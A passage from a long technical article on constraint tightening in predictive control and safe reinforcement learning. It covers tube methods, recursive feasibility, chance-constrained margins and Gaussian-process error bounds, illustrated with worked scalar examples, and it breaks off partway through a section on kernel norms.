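# Constraint tightening from robust predictive control in reinforcement learning

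## Constraints, model error and learned policies

Constraint tightening is a control engineering technique for keeping a system within its limits when its behavior can't be predicted exactly. The designer replaces each limit with a stricter one for the controller to use in planning. Suppose a reactor must stay below 100 °C and its temperature can exceed the forecast by at most 4 °C. A plan whose forecast stays below 96 °C then keeps the reactor below 100 °C. The 4 °C is the margin, which process engineers call a back-off, usually when they set it by simulation or statistics.

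Constraint tightening comes from predictive control, where engineers traditionally write down a model of the system and assume a bound on its error. Researchers have since adopted it in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour through trial and reward. There, the controller is learned from data, as is often the model and sometimes even the limit. The 4 °C may then also be an estimate, which could be too small.

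### States, policies and costs

Both fields start from the Markov decision process. At each time step $t$, the system is in a state $x_t$ (for example, the position and speed of a robot), the controller chooses an action $u_t$, and the system moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on $x_t$ and $u_t$. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing the action from the state. Each step gives a reward $r(x_t,u_t)$, and the aim is to find the policy that maximizes the expected total reward $J_R(\pi)$. Many formulations discount later rewards by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 per time step.

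A constrained Markov decision process adds a constraint cost $c(x_t,u_t)\ge 0$ and a budget $d$ for its expected total:

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c(x_t,u_t)\Big]\le d.$$

The cost might be 1 on each step where the robot touches an obstacle and 0 otherwise. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) explains that this formulation is popular largely because the constraint has the same mathematical form as the objective. An algorithm can subtract $\lambda$ times the cost from the reward, maximise the difference by ordinary methods, and raise $\lambda$ while the cost exceeds the budget. These algorithms are called "Lagrangian".

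### Predictive control

Predictive control handles constraints more directly. At every time step, an optimiser uses a model to simulate the next $N$ steps from the current state, where $N$ is the horizon. It searches for the sequence of actions that minimises an objective while keeping every predicted state within the constraints. The controller applies only the first action, measures the resulting state, and solves the problem again.

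A car's plan over a finite horizon of $N$ steps can satisfy every constraint and still end a metre from a wall at full speed. The optimiser may then find no admissible plan at the next time step. Designers therefore require the plan to end in a terminal set, where a known controller keeps the system safe. A suitable terminal set makes the planning problem recursively feasible, which means that if it has a solution now, it will have one at every later step.

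The simplest version, nominal predictive control, assumes the model's single prediction is correct. Robust versions plan for a bounded set of possible outcomes, and stochastic versions plan for a probability distribution over them. Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) compare the two fields in *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* and call constraint handling "inherent" to predictive control and "hard to achieve" in reinforcement learning. Their entry for predictive control under uncertainty reads "guarantees with known uncertainty", so the guarantees depend on knowing that uncertainty.

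In *Safe Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control*, Mowbray, Petsagkourakis and colleagues (2021) give two reasons to train a policy even when a model is available. Reinforcement learning needs only samples from the model, whereas conventional stochastic or robust optimisation needs formulas for how uncertainty passes through it. A trained policy also avoids solving an optimisation problem at every time step. But they add that many process-control studies test a policy on the same model it was trained on, which cannot show how the policy performs when the model is wrong.

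### Disturbance and model error

Two different things can push a real system away from its prediction:

$$x_{t+1}=f(x_t,u_t)+e(x_t,u_t)+w_t.$$

Here $f$ is the model and $w_t$ is the disturbance, an outside influence that the controller neither chooses nor predicts, such as a gust of wind. The model error is $e$, for instance the effect of a payload heavier than the designer thought. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar split between prior knowledge of the dynamics and an unknown remainder.

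Measurements can reveal model error because it is the same whenever the system returns to the same state and takes the same action, while the gust differs each time. Statisticians call uncertainty from lack of data epistemic, and uncertainty from randomness in the system itself aleatoric. More data reduces only epistemic uncertainty.

Classical robust control often puts both terms into one bounded set and designs for the worst member of that set. This is simple, but as Brunke and colleagues point out, a cautious choice of the set produces tight constraints and usually poor performance, which is the main reason for learning a better model or a smaller set. However, the model error depends on which states the system visits, and a new policy may take it to states that the old data hardly covers.

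### Three kinds of constraint

"The system respects its limits" can mean at least three things, and the guarantees differ a great deal in strength.

A constraint on expected total cost, as in the constrained Markov decision process, limits an average over many runs. A chance constraint requires the state to stay within its limits with a stated probability, say 99%. A robust constraint requires the state to stay within its limits at all times, under every disturbance the error bound allows. Brunke and colleagues rank these as increasing levels of safety, with the expectation constraint at the lowest level, where a method only encourages safe behaviour. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) formulates the strict version for reinforcement learning as a decision process with a hard cost limit at every step.

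A chance constraint can apply to each time step separately or jointly to the whole trajectory. If each of 100 steps is safe with probability 99% and the steps are independent, the whole run is safe with a probability of only about 37%. Mowbray and colleagues therefore use the joint form for batch processes.

An expectation constraint can imply a joint chance constraint, but only if its budget is very small. Wachi and colleagues show that the probability of at least one violation is never more than the expected number of violations, because the probability of a union is at most the sum of the probabilities. An expected count of 0.05 violations per run therefore keeps the chance of any violation at or below 5%. An expected count of 25 gives no useful bound, because a probability is never more than 1.

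Budgets of 25 are quite normal. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, study simulated robot tasks with this budget and episodes of up to 1,000 steps. In their example, a policy has zero cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost of 10 is well within the budget, but one episode in ten has a cost four times the budget. By the same arithmetic, the budget would allow 25 episodes in 100 with a cost of 100, or 25 one-point violations in every episode. *TRC* (2023) illustrates the same problem with two policies that an expectation constraint cannot distinguish, because their costs have the same mean but different variances.

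Tetteh and Fleming also measured the effect by running five standard algorithms on three navigation tasks. The mean cost of the worst 10% of episodes was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. This range is slightly misleading as evidence about expectation constraints, because eight of the nine combinations of algorithm and task also exceeded the budget on average. The exception was constrained policy optimisation (CPO), a widely used algorithm, on one task. Its mean cost was 19, within budget, but its worst 10% of episodes averaged 139. This result rests on three training runs, and the policy earned little reward. A policy can logically meet a mean budget while its worst episodes far exceed it, but it is less clear how often good policies do this.

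### Why optimisation finds the errors

Optimising a policy against an inexact model favours policies that benefit from the model's errors, even if those errors are random. The optimiser compares many policies and keeps the one that looks best, and a policy can look best because it is good or because the model overestimates its performance. This is called model exploitation. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021) describes it as a search that ends in parts of the state space where the model is "erroneously optimistic". *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) adds that these tend to be states and actions outside the training data, where nothing has corrected the model.

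*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) formalizes this by calling two models exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite order, so that switching from one policy to the other improves performance under one model and worsens it under the other. For systems with finitely many states and actions, the paper proves that such a reversal exists for practically any two models that do not rank all policies identically, provided the set of policies allows small changes in every direction. Considering only nearly optimal policies does not rule out such reversals.

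The theorem shows that a reversal exists. It does not show that the reversal is large, or that an optimiser will run into it. A second result in the paper bears on size. Let $\delta$ be the largest distance between the two models' next-state distributions, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. Then no reversal larger than $\varepsilon$ can occur if

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}<\sqrt{\varepsilon/\delta}.$$

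The left-hand side is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps that matter. The largest reversal this bound allows therefore grows with the square of the horizon, from about $100\,\delta$ for a horizon of 10 to about $10{,}000\,\delta$ for a horizon of 100. Actual reversals may be much smaller.

Two papers offer evidence that short horizons help. *When to Trust Your Model* (2019) compared a trained policy's returns in the learned model with its returns in the real environment on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and found them highly correlated when the model rollouts were short. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports small gaps between predicted and actual returns on a pendulum-like task, and suggests that a short horizon and replanning at every step are likely reasons. Each result covers a single task and measures reward rather than constraint satisfaction. A policy may earn roughly the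 predicted return and still violate a constraint if the limit is slightly closer than the model predicts.

Errors in estimated cost are more harmful than errors in estimated reward, as *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) explains. An error in the estimated reward does no harm as long as the better action still scores higher, but the algorithm compares the estimated cost with a fixed number, so its absolute level matters. Even if the errors average to zero, the lowest of several estimates tends to be too low. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes how this bias can build up when the algorithm uses the low estimate for one state as the training target for others. In its tests, a standard Lagrangian algorithm severely underestimated cost and satisfied its constraint poorly. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*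 (2026) calls such underestimation a key factor behind violations, and Li and Kooij (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, attribute violations to both underestimation and exploration that ignores cost.

### The margin and its price

A margin answers this problem directly. Write $g(\pi)$ for the true value of the constrained quantity under policy $\pi$ and $\hat g(\pi)$ for its estimate. Suppose that $g(\pi)\le\hat g(\pi)+b$ for every policy the optimiser may choose. If the optimiser then has to satisfy

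$$\hat g(\pi)\le d-b,$$

it follows that $g(\pi)\le d$. The optimiser can still drift towards policies that the estimate flatters, but the estimate cannot flatter any of them by more than $b$.

The bound must hold for every policy, not just one fixed in advance, because the optimiser chooses a policy after seeing the estimates. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* applies the same kind of tightening by replacing the estimated cost with an upper confidence bound, a deliberately high value computed from several separately trained estimates. This tightens the constraint, since adding $b$ to the cost is equivalent to subtracting $b$ from the budget.

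Tightening constraints shrinks the set of admissible policies, sometimes until no useful policy remains. When Tetteh and Fleming tried four families of stronger constraints in the navigation tasks with many hazards, reward fell towards zero while the worst-decile cost stayed far above the budget. On two simulated locomotion tasks, however, training with a lower budget brought the tail cost within the limit and preserved the reward. None of these constraints used a margin computed from an error bound, so the experiment does not test the argument above, but it does suggest that tightening works only where behaviour that is both safe and useful is already available.

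### The chain from bound to guarantee

In a dynamic system the error also accumulates. Suppose a cart's predicted position can be wrong by up to 2 cm per step. Without correction, the prediction for ten steps ahead can be wrong by 20 cm, and the plan must keep the cart that far from the wall at that point. (Feedback can hold the error down, and the computation of tubes and tightened sets takes account of it.) This small example already contains the five links that the methods share in one form or another:

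1. an error bound (2 cm per step);
2. its growth over time (20 cm after ten steps);
3. a tightened constraint (stay 20 cm from the wall);
4. a policy or controller that respects the tightened constraint;
5. a guarantee that the real system meets the original constraint, conditional on the bound.

Methods differ mainly in which of these they take from data.

| Method | What learning supplies | Link affected |
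|---|---|---|
| Classical robust predictive control | Nothing; the engineer assumes the bound | None |
| Gaussian processes, statistical models that return a prediction with a variance | The model, and an error bound that varies with state and action | Error bound, and through it the growth |
| Back-offs in policy training | The policy, and a margin tuned on simulated runs | Tightened constraint and policy |
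| Predictive safety filters | The policy that proposes actions; a predictive controller still checks them | Policy |
| Barrier functions, which limit how fast the state may approach the boundary | A correction to the model and a bound on what error remains | Error bound; a condition on the current step replaces growth over a horizon |
| Reachability analysis, which computes the states from which safety is still possible | The range of disturbances | Error bound |
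| Neural-network ensembles and conformal calibration, which sets a bound from past prediction errors | An uncertainty score or an error quantile in place of a proven bound | Error bound |
| Learned cost functions | The quantity that the constraint limits | Error bound, which now concerns the cost |
| Constraints inferred from demonstrations | The limit itself | The original constraint, before any tightening |

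Real systems often combine several rows. Mowbray and colleagues learn a Gaussian-process model, use its variance as the margin, tune the margin's size, and train a policy against the result. Four of the five links therefore depend on data.

A program cannot learn the guarantee, which is an if-then statement. Brunke and colleagues note that safety guarantees can derive only from the assumptions and structure in the formal problem. If an engineer assumes a disturbance of at most 2 cm, the guarantee is only as reliable as that assumption. If a statistical procedure supplies the 2 cm with 95% confidence, the guarantee is subject to the same 5% chance of error and also depends on the procedure's assumptions. If the 2 cm is the spread among the predictions of a few neural networks, the if-then statement is still true, but the probability that its condition holds has not been established.

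## How predictive control computes a tightened constraint set

In the cart example, the margin reached 20 cm after ten steps because nothing corrected the error. Tube predictive control accounts for the controller's later corrections when computing the margin, so the margin levels off instead of growing without limit.

Tube methods fix the correction rule in advance and optimise only the nominal trajectory. In principle, an optimiser could also plan the corrections by searching over policies that specify an action for every state the disturbances might produce, and judging each policy by its worst case. Raković and Mayne (2005), in *A Simple Tube Controller for Efficient Robust Model Predictive Control*, call finding such a policy "usually prohibitively difficult".

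### Separating the error from the plan

Take a linear system with known matrices $A$ and $B$:

$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+w_t,\qquad w_t\in W.$$

Here $W$ is a bounded convex set that contains zero. As in classical robust design, $w_t$ covers both the disturbance and the model error. The state must stay in a set $X$ and the action in a set $U$.

The nominal system is the same system without $w$. It has its own state $z_t$ and planned action $v_t$:

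$$z_{t+1}=Az_t+Bv_t.$$

The error is $e_t=x_t-z_t$. The controller applies the planned action plus a correction proportional to the error, $u_t=v_t+Ke_t$, where $K$ is the feedback gain. Subtracting the nominal equation from the real one gives

$$e_{t+1}=(A+BK)e_t+w_t.$$

The error does not depend on the planned actions, so an engineer can bound it once, before the system runs, and the bound applies to every plan. The gain $K$ must make the powers of $A+BK$ shrink to zero, so that the effect of each disturbance dies away.

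The possible errors after $k$ steps form a set $E_k$. It starts as $E_0=\{0\}$ and grows according to

$$E_{k+1}=(A+BK)E_k\oplus W,$$

where $\oplus$ is the Minkowski sum, the set of all sums of one element from each set. The tube is the sequence of sets $z_k\oplus E_k$. Langson and colleagues, in *Robust model predictive control using tubes* (2004), use such a tube to steer a linear system to a terminal set in a given number of steps, whatever the admissible disturbances.

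The planner now needs the nominal states around which the whole cross-section of the tube fits inside $X$. The Pontryagin difference gives exactly this set:

$$X\ominus E=\{z : z+e\in X\ \text{for every } e\in E\}.$$

For instance, $[-1,1]\ominus[-0.2,0.2]=[-0.8,0.8]$. The tightened constraints are

$$z_k\in X\ominus E_k,\qquad v_k\in U\ominus KE_k.$$

The second constraint reserves part of the actuator's range for the correction $Ke_k$, because a plan that used the full range would leave none for it.

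In practice, nobody has to construct the sets $E_k$ explicitly. If a state constraint has the form $c^\top x\le d$, its margin $m_k$ is the largest value of $c^\top e$ over $E_k$. The error is a sum of the effects of $k$ separate disturbances, so the worst case is a sum of separate worst cases:

$$m_k=\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\max_{w\in W}c^\top(A+BK)^i w.$$

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust MPC* (Zanon and Gros, 2019) points out that when $W$ is a polyhedron, each term is a small linear program that can be solved in parallel with the others.

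### A scalar example

Consider a system with one state and one action:

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+u_t+w_t,\qquad |w_t|\le 0.1,\qquad x_t\le 1,\qquad |u_t|\le 0.5.$$

With a feedback gain of $K=-0.5$, the error follows $e_{t+1}=0.5e_t+w_t$. After one step the error is at most 0.1. After two steps, half of that error remains and a new disturbance adds at most 0.1, so the bound is 0.15. The bound is 0.175 after three steps and approaches $0.1/(1-0.5)=0.2$ in the long run. The nominal state must therefore stay at or below 0.8. The correction $-0.5e$ never exceeds 0.1 in size, so the planned action must lie between $-0.4$ and $0.4$.

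This margin is the smallest that works for this gain. If the nominal state stays at 0.8 and the disturbance is 0.1 at every step, the error approaches 0.2 and the real state approaches 1.

Without feedback, the margin grows by 0.1 at each step. After ten steps it equals 1, so the planner must keep the nominal state at or below zero.

A stronger gain would reduce the long-run state margin in this example without reserving more of the actuator's range. For any gain between $-1$ and 0, the long-run state margin is 0.1 divided by the size of the gain, while the long-run input margin is always 0.1. A gain of $-1$ would therefore halve the state margin. Larger systems usually involve a trade-off between the two margins. Raković and Mayne choose the correction rule with an optimiser that minimises a weighted sum of the fractions of the state and input limits that the tube uses up.

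Their example is a double integrator, a standard model of position and velocity under a single input. The disturbance can reach 0.5 in each coordinate, the states have upper limits of 1.85 and 2, and the input may not exceed 2.4 in magnitude. The margins calculated from their published solution are 0.925 and 1.0 for the states, exactly half of each limit, and about 0.88 for the input, or 37% of its limit. Even an optimised tube can evidently take up much of the allowed range. However, the disturbance here is large relative to the limits, so these figures are a poor guide to how much range a typical system would lose.

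### The terminal set and recursive feasibility

Tightening every step of one plan does not ensure that the next planning problem has a solution. Chisci and colleagues (2001), in *Systems with persistent disturbances*, observe that constraints and disturbances together can make a predictive controller's planning problem infeasible. To address this, they restrict the constraints by suitable amounts along the horizon.

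In the version Zanon and Gros describe, the controller sets $z_0$ to the measured state at every time step and plans from there to a terminal set $Z_f$ under the tightened constraints. The error at the start of each plan is zero, so the correction $Ke$ never acts directly. The gain only accounts for later replanning, which can compensate for disturbances.

The proof of recursive feasibility constructs a new plan out of the old one. Suppose a plan exists at time $t$. The controller applies its first action and the disturbance $w_t$ moves the system to $x_{t+1}=z_1+w_t$. The new plan follows the old one from its second step onwards and adds the correction for this single disturbance:

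$$z'_k=z_{k+1}+(A+BK)^k w_t,\qquad v'_k=v_{k+1}+K(A+BK)^k w_t.$$

The old state $z_{k+1}$ respected the margin for $k+1$ steps ahead. The new state $z'_k$ needs only the smaller margin for $k$ steps ahead. By the formula for the margin, the difference is

$$m_{k+1}-m_k=\max_{w\in W}c^\top(A+BK)^k w,$$

which is the most that one disturbance can still matter after $k$ steps. The relaxation of the margin therefore always covers the shift in the plan. In the scalar example, a disturbance of 0.1 raises the new plan by 0.05 one step later, while the margin at that point falls from 0.15 to 0.1. The same calculation works for the inputs.

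The old plan is one step too short, and the terminal controller supplies the missing action. For this to work, the terminal set must satisfy two conditions:

1. Every state in $Z_f$, together with the terminal controller's action there, satisfies the tightened constraints.
2. The terminal controller keeps the nominal state in $Z_f$ even after the addition of what remains of the disturbance, $(A+BK)^N w_t$, where $N$ is the horizon.

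In the scalar example, the interval $[-0.8,0.8]$ with the controller $v=-0.5z$ meets both conditions. The action has magnitude at most 0.4, and the next nominal state has magnitude at most 0.4, plus a remainder of at most 0.05. The extended plan is therefore admissible, so if a solution exists at time $t$, one also exists at time $t+1$ and, by induction, at all later times. Every plan starts at the measured state with a margin of zero, so the real state satisfies the original constraint at each step.

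In *Robust model predictive control of constrained linear systems with bounded disturbances* (2005), Mayne, Seron and Raković let the optimiser also choose the nominal initial state $z_0$, which no longer has to equal the measured state. The tube has a constant cross-section $R$ that is robustly invariant, so an error inside $R$ stays inside $R$ whatever the disturbance. The measured state only has to lie in $z_0\oplus R$, and the correction now acts on the real system.

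Feasibility is easier to prove in this arrangement. The old plan, without its first step, is still admissible because the new error also lies in $R$. The terminal set needs to be invariant only for the nominal system, which has no disturbances. But the plan must include the full margin from the start. In the scalar example, this margin is 0.2 at the first predicted step, although one disturbance can move the state by only 0.1. Raković and Mayne prove that a controller of this kind brings the system exponentially fast to $R$, and they describe the online problem as only marginally more complex than ordinary predictive control.

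Both proofs fail if a disturbance falls outside $W$. If the scalar system's next nominal state is 0.9, which the one-step margin permits, a disturbance of 0.3 moves the system to 1.2, and no plan that starts there satisfies the constraint. Zanon and Gros estimate $W$ from observed transitions and therefore expect this to happen occasionally. The controller would then find no action and stop working, so they let its plans violate the state constraints, with a large penalty in the objective. Provided the penalty is large enough, the solution is unchanged whenever a feasible plan exists. Relaxing the constraints this way keeps the controller running but does not restore the guarantee. They also note that without further assumptions, no finite set of samples can guarantee that a bounded set contains every future transition.

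### Margins that hold with a stated probability

A worst-case margin is sometimes larger than necessary, because a long run of maximal disturbances in the same direction may be very unlikely. Stochastic predictive control instead computes a margin that the error exceeds with at most a chosen probability.

Suppose the disturbances in the scalar example are independent and Gaussian with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.05. The error is then also Gaussian, and its variance follows

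$$\sigma_{k+1}^2=0.5^2\sigma_k^2+0.05^2,\qquad \sigma_0=0.$$

The variance approaches $0.0025/0.75$ in the long run, so the standard deviation approaches about 0.058. A Gaussian variable has a 95% probability of being less than 1.645 standard deviations above its mean, so the long-run margin is $1.645\times 0.058\approx 0.095$, less than half the worst-case margin of 0.2.

The factor 1.645 is correct only if the distribution really is Gaussian. If the engineer knows just the mean and the variance, Cantelli's inequality gives a bound for every possible distribution:

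$$P(e\ge t)\le\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+t^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side to 5% gives $t=\sigma\sqrt{0.95/0.05}\approx 4.36\,\sigma$ and a long-run margin of about 0.25. The table compares the margins, assuming $|w|\le 0.1$ in the worst-case columns and a standard deviation of 0.05 in the others.

| Steps ahead | Worst case, no feedback | Worst case, gain −0.5 | Gaussian 95%, gain −0.5 | Cantelli 95%, gain −0.5 |
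|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.082 | 0.218 |
| 2 | 0.200 | 0.150 | 0.092 | 0.244 |
| 3 | 0.300 | 0.175 | 0.094 | 0.250 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.200 | 0.095 | 0.252 |
| Long run | no limit | 0.200 | 0.095 | 0.252 |

A 95% margin can exceed a worst-case margin because the two rest on different assumptions. Cantelli's inequality allows disturbances of any size as long as their variance matches the assumed value. An engineer who also knew that the disturbance never exceeds 0.1 would use the worst-case margin.

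These probabilities apply to a single step. To keep a whole run of 100 steps safe with probability 95%, the engineer could allow each step a violation probability of 0.05%, since these add up to 5% over the run. The Gaussian margin would then roughly double to 0.19. The Cantelli margin would rise to about 2.6, so the nominal state would have to stay below $-1.6$. A distribution-free margin based only on the variance is therefore of little use for long runs with a strict joint requirement.

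Gaussian disturbances also undermine the feasibility proof, because they have no upper limit. Sooner or later one will push the system to a state from which no admissible plan exists. If $e$ is unbounded, the gain makes the input term $Ke$ unbounded too, so a chance constraint replaces the hard limit on the input. One of two remedies that Hewing (2020) proposes for linear systems in *Predictive Control of Uncertain Systems* is a recovery mechanism that takes over when the planning problem has no solution. With it, Hewing claims the first proof that chance constraints hold in actual operation for linear systems with Gaussian disturbances.

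The other remedy, indirect feedback, computes each nominal state from the previous one and never resets it to the measured state. The tightened constraints apply only to this nominal state, so a disturbance cannot make the planning problem infeasible. The measured state enters the objective, so the plan still responds to disturbances. The distribution of the error at each time is also known in advance, because the error equation does not contain the planned actions. One drawback is that the constraints do not change when a large disturbance pushes the real system close to its limit, so only the objective and the correction $Ke$ bring the system back. Hewing also describes an extension of this scheme that handles hard input limits.

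### Nonlinear systems

In a nonlinear system the planned actions don't drop out of the error equation, because the same error can grow in one region and shrink in another. The simplest remedy is a Lipschitz constant $L$, a number such that one step of the model never increases the distance between two states by more than a factor of $L$ when both receive the same action. If the disturbance adds at most $\bar w$ per step, the error after $k$ steps is at most

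$$\bar w\,(1+L+L^2+\dots+L^{k-1}).$$

*End-to-End Differentiable Predictive Control with Probabilistic Constraint-Satisfaction Guarantees for Building Demand Response* (Xu, Zhi and colleagues, 2026) attributes this construction to Marruedo and colleagues and describes it as transparent but potentially very conservative. With $\bar w=0.1$ and $L=1.1$, the margin grows from about 1.6 after ten steps to about 5.7 after twenty.

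The bound grows so fast because it ignores feedback. Köhler, Soloperto and colleagues (2019), in *A computationally efficient robust model predictive control framework for uncertain nonlinear systems*, replace the Lipschitz constant with a contraction rate $\rho<1$. They assume that the system is incrementally stabilisable. This means that some feedback brings the real state closer to any admissible nominal trajectory, at least while the two are close enough already. A function $V$, which behaves like a squared distance, measures how far apart they are, and with the feedback it satisfies

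$$V_{\text{next}}\le\rho^2 V.$$

The tube then needs only one number per step, its size $s_k$, which bounds $\sqrt V$. If $\bar w$ is the most that one disturbance can add to $\sqrt V$, then

$$s_{k+1}=\rho s_k+\bar w,\qquad s_k=\frac{1-\rho^k}{1-\rho}\,\bar w.$$

The margin for constraint $j$ is $c_js_k$, where the constant $c_j$ converts tube size into the units of that constraint. With $\rho=0.5$, $\bar w=0.1$ and $c_j=1$, the formula reproduces the margins of the scalar example. Köhler and colleagues show that the Lipschitz method is a special case of this recursion, with ordinary distance, no feedback and $\rho=L$. The scalar system has $L=1$, so this case reproduces the column without feedback.

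The planner needs only the numbers, not the function $V$ or the feedback, so the online problem is little harder than nominal planning. A competing method also optimises the tube's shape and the gain. For a system with ten states and three inputs, it adds 55 state variables and 30 decision variables, whereas the scalar tube adds one of each. The scalar tube is somewhat conservative because its single rate describes the slowest contraction in any direction, so for linear systems its margins are generally larger than those of Chisci and colleagues. *A Constraint-Tightening Approach to Nonlinear Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (2019) uses the same stabilisability assumption to build tubes for chance constraints.

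The hard part is finding a valid $\rho$. Xu and colleagues explain that this is especially difficult for learned models that predict from a window of past measurements. The state of such a model includes its recent history, and each step copies most of that history forward. The copied part doesn't contract in the usual norm, so Xu and colleagues estimate their margins from observed prediction errors instead.

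Even for a linear model, the rate is easy to get wrong. Fici, Wahby and colleagues (2026), in *Region of Attraction Estimation for Linear Quadratic Regulator*, control a simulated two-wheeled robot that has to balance upright. They linearise its dynamics, allow for a disturbance of up to 0.075 V on a motor input with a limit of 2.2 V, and compute the size $\delta_i$ of an ellipsoidal tube from

$$\delta_{i+1}=0.815\,\delta_i+\delta_1,\qquad \delta_0=0.$$

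Over the 20-step horizon, the tube grows to about 5.3 times its size after one step, compared with 20 times without contraction.

However, the published matrix inequality only guarantees that the squared distance shrinks by a factor of 0.815 per step, so the distance itself is only certain to shrink by a factor of $\sqrt{0.815}\approx 0.90$. At that rate, the tube would reach about 9 times its first-step size, and the published margins would be too small by a factor of about 1.7 at the end of the horizon. The inequality may be misprinted, and the actual gain may contract the distance faster than it requires. In any case, the tube covers disturbances to the motor voltage but not the error from linearising the dynamics, and the planner can violate the state constraints for a penalty. The recursion therefore does not guarantee that the robot stays within its limits.

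### When the error bound depends on the state

So far the disturbance bound has been the same everywhere. A model is usually more accurate in some regions than in others, so a constant bound has to be large enough for the least accurate region. Köhler and colleagues let the bound depend on the nominal state, the action and the size of the tube. The tube's size matters because the real state may be anywhere inside it, including places where the model is less accurate than at the nominal state.

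Suppose the bound in the scalar example is $0.1+0.2|x|$. At the edge of the tube, the state can be as large as $|z|+s$, so

$$s_{k+1}=0.5s_k+0.1+0.2(|z_k|+s_k)=0.7s_k+0.1+0.2|z_k|.$$

The effective contraction rate has worsened from 0.5 to 0.7. If the nominal state stays at 0.4, the tube approaches a size of 0.6, and the two add up to the limit of 1. The largest nominal state the planner can hold has therefore fallen from 0.8 to 0.4. If the bound grew by 0.5 or more per unit of state, the feedback could no longer offset this growth and the tube would grow without limit. For linear systems with uncertain parameters, Köhler and colleagues likewise require the contraction rate and this growth coefficient to sum to less than 1.

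The planner now computes the size of the tube together with the trajectory, because the margins depend on the route. It can avoid regions where the model is poor, or cross them early in the plan. With $\rho=0.5$ and a bound that does not depend on the tube's size, a disturbance in the first of ten steps contributes 1/512 of its original size to the final tube. A long horizon therefore allows for considerable uncertainty near the start, as long as the constraints hold along the way.

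Recursive feasibility in this setting also requires that the error bound not increase when the tube shrinks. After each step, the new tube lies inside the old one, and if its error bound were larger, the new plan could need a wider margin than the old one provided. The bound must also stay the same from one planning step to the next, which is why Zanon and Gros restrict their feasibility result to fixed parameters. If new data enlarge the estimated disturbance set, all the margins widen, and the shifted plan may no longer satisfy them. Both requirements matter for Gaussian-process models, because their error bounds vary with the state and change as data arrive.

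## From a Gaussian-process model to an error bound

A tube whose size depends on the state requires a bound on the model error at every state and action. Gaussian-process regression can provide one from measured transitions. It estimates the model error and a standard deviation that is small near the data and large far from it. Multiplying this standard deviation by a factor $\beta$ gives the bound, and the difficult part is choosing $\beta$.

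### Gaussian-process regression

In this section, $f$ is the unknown function. In control this is usually the model error, so the engineer subtracts the model's prediction from each measured next state and treats the remainder as a noisy measurement:

$$y_i=f(x_i)+\varepsilon_i.$$

Here $x_i$ combines the state and the action, and the noise $\varepsilon_i$ includes the disturbance during that step.

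The engineer first chooses a kernel $k(x,x')$, which sets how strongly the values of $f$ at two inputs are correlated before any data arrive. The customary choice, according to the review by Scampicchio, Arcari and colleagues (2025), *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control*, is the squared-exponential kernel. With a prior variance of 1, it is

$$k(x,x')=\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|x-x'\|^2}{2\ell^2}\Big).$$

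The length scale $\ell$ is roughly the distance over which $f$ can change appreciably. Given the measurements, the value of $f$ at an input $x$ has a Gaussian distribution with mean and variance

$$\mu(x)=k_x^\top(G+\sigma_n^2I)^{-1}y,\qquad \sigma^2(x)=k(x,x)-k_x^\top(G+\sigma_n^2I)^{-1}k_x.$$

The vector $k_x$ holds the kernel values between $x$ and the measured inputs, the matrix $G$ holds those among the measured inputs, and $\sigma_n^2$ is the assumed noise variance.

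Suppose $\sigma_n=0.1$. Before any data, $\sigma$ is 1 everywhere. One measurement reduces it to about 0.1 at the measured input, and eleven measurements there reduce it to about 0.03. $\sigma$ is still 1 many length scales away from that input.

The measured values $y$ enter the formula for $\mu$ but not the one for $\sigma$. With fixed kernel settings, the standard deviation therefore depends only on where the engineer measured, and it does not grow when the measurements are far from the model's predictions.

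### The uniform bound as a disturbance set

The bound that tube methods need has the form

$$|f(x)-\mu(x)|\le\beta\,\sigma(x)\quad\text{for every input } x,$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Many versions also hold after every number of measurements. A Gaussian variable lies within two standard deviations of its mean about 95% of the time, which makes $\beta=2$ look reasonable. But that figure applies to one input fixed in advance, whereas a controller chooses its inputs after seeing the data.

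The engineer adds $\mu$ to the model, and the remaining error lies between $-\beta\sigma$ and $\beta\sigma$. This interval replaces the disturbance set $W$.

In the scalar example, with feedback gain $-0.5$, the long-run margin is twice the largest error per step. Suppose $\sigma=0.03$ throughout the region the tube covers, and there is no other disturbance. With $\beta=2$, the error per step is at most 0.06 and the margin is 0.12, so the nominal state may go up to $1-0.12=0.88$. With $\beta=5$, the margin is 0.30 and the nominal state may go only up to 0.70. If the engineer uses $\beta=2$ when the correct value is 5, the real state can reach $0.88+0.30=1.18$, which is above the limit of 1.

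A very large $\beta$, chosen for caution, can instead leave no admissible plan. With $\beta=20$, the margin is 1.2 and the feedback correction may need an action of 0.6, but the actuator can deliver only 0.5. If the disturbance of up to 0.1 from the original example is also present, every margin grows by another 0.2.

### What $\beta$ depends on

One family of bounds treats $f$ as a fixed function, so that only the noise is random. These bounds need a limit on how complicated $f$ is, and they measure this by its norm in the kernel's function space (its reproducing kernel Hilbert space). This space contains all weighted sums of kernel bumps, $f(x)=\sum_i\alpha_ik(x,x_i)$, and the limits of such sums. The squared norm of a sum is

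$$\|f\|^2=\sum_i\sum_j\alpha_i\alpha_jk(x_i,x_j).$$

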